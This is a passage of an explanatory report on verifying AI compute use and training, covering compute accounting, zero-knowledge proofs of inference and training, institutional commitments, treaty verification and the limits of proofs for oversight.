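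*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes similar accounting for a whole company. The company would log the GPU-hours of every workload, estimate its idle capacity and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In one example, 64% of computing capacity goes to research on more capable models, 19% goes to customers and 7% is idle. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

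For a company with a million H100s, a 6% error would equal 60,000 GPUs, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five days. Such an audit could verify a large shift in how a company uses its chips but could not rule out a single training run of that size.

Proofs of inference could help auditors check the part of the log that covers customers. Some customers do not allow the company to store their text, so the auditor cannot read it or recompute the answers. A proof could keep the text private and still show that the approved model processed a certain number of tokens. The company would have to make the proof before deleting the text, because the prover needs it.

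### Proving facts about training

Researchers have also tried to prove how a model was trained, but proving every step is slow. *zkLLMPoT*, a paper from October 2026, cites Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about 28 years.

zkLLMPoT itself proves something about the finished model instead:

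1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to them.
4. The trainer proves the committed model's score on those texts.

The computation required does not depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The researchers estimated these times by adding up timings of individual operations, run on an A100 GPU with synthetic data, and did not time complete proofs. They interpolated some of the times for non-linear functions.

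A company could use such a proof to support a claim that it had adapted a model to medicine. In earlier research cited by the paper, this kind of adaptation reduced average prediction loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 (perplexity from 3.7 to 2.7). An unusually low loss on one document can also suggest that the model memorised it.

But models trained on different data, or with different amounts of compute, can get the same score, so the proof cannot show that a company kept to a limit on training compute or left out forbidden data. The paper warns against reading a certificate as "a broader guarantee about a model's safety, provenance, or fitness".

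A proposal from June 2026 covers the training run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe the following procedure:

1. Before training, the company commits to the model's architecture, the training data, the initial weights and a limit on the total number of operations.
2. During training, the GPUs hash some of the intermediate values in every layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between machines.
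3. An auditor picks a training step and some random values from it. The company repeats the step from saved weights and proves that the selected values match the hashes and follow from the committed procedure.
4. The proof also updates a running total of operations and shows that it is still below the limit.

Each training step of a 405-billion-parameter model on 16 million tokens takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the company could no longer produce valid proofs after about 257,000 steps.

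The network devices provide evidence outside the company's control. Without them, the company could produce consistent hashes for a training run that never took place. The random checks are good at finding widespread errors. If at least 1% of the values in a calculation are wrong, 4,605 checks miss all of them at most about once in 10²⁰ attempts. However, the checks would almost always miss a single wrong value.

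Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable, which they report added 1.6 to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. Hashing the values with one method added another 1.6 to 3.3%, but the estimate for the large model assumes an improved version that adds only 0.5 to 1.5%. The estimate also leaves out a common way of splitting layers between GPUs, for which existing repeatable software reduces communication speed by 64 to 89%.

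Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change the weights. They write that nobody has done this for a model with a million parameters, although Kaizen's image network is ten times that size. This discrepancy may be because they want to prove the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, not an integer version. Their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

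A working system would still count only the operations in the declared run. A company could secretly train a model elsewhere and present the result as its initial weights, unless the auditor required those weights to come from a public random seed. It could also use a large undeclared model to write the training data.

### What institutions ask for

Anthropic had publicly committed to developing a prototype of provable inference before the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026, and it released FlashProve less than six months later. The commitment did not cover proving Claude's everyday replies. Anthropic says proofs of inference could "contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance with limits on AI development.

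FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised the workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers. In their summary, they similarly conclude that reliable assurance will probably require a combination of hardware, cryptography and outside measurements. Many of these methods are not yet ready for large-scale use.

The EU's AI Act does not require proofs of inference or training. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, its compute threshold relies on companies' own reports. The Act comes closest in its rules on labelling AI-generated content, where a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, mentions cryptographic methods for proving where content came from.

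The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Such evaluators rely on access to the company rather than on cryptographic proofs, but they could also ask for proofs.

Amodei has proposed a law that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Regulators could use proofs of inference in the audits, but to enforce a speed limit they would also need to know how companies use the chips that aren't running the proven inference.

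A treaty would need stronger evidence, because a government has more resources to cheat than a company. The workshop's summary says that hardware attestation is probably not enough by itself when the suspected cheater controls the data centre. A cryptographic proof avoids this problem, and each country can write its own software to check it. But inspectors still need physical access to find chips for which nobody has supplied proofs.

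*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better verification tools, the data centres could reopen for permitted work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that such tools must exist before negotiations begin. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because it has been in force since 1975 without a system for verifying compliance.

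### Do proofs make oversight easier or weaker?

Supporters argue that proofs let outsiders check a company's claims about its model without receiving the weights. Outside evaluators often have few resources and little insight into how companies develop models, and a company may refuse to share its weights for commercial or security reasons. With a zero-knowledge proof, a regulator, a journalist and a competitor can all check the same claim without being able to leak the weights.

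A company could offer a proof of a narrow claim as a substitute for giving evaluators access. A valid proof that it served an approved model might falsely reassure people who do not realise that the proof excludes the company's internal models, just as a fairness certificate can mislead people who do not know which dataset it covers. A proof also covers only a statement written in advance, whereas an embedded evaluator might notice an alarming test result that nobody had thought to ask about.

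Even a perfectly enforced rule can fail to achieve its purpose. If better algorithms let a company train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a proof that training used fewer than 10²⁵ would be true but of little use.

Regulators could reduce these risks by writing the statement themselves and requiring companies to publish it in plain language next to the proof. For example, a company might have to state that an approved model produced 299 randomly selected answers in October, and list the services, internal models and data centres that the check did not cover.
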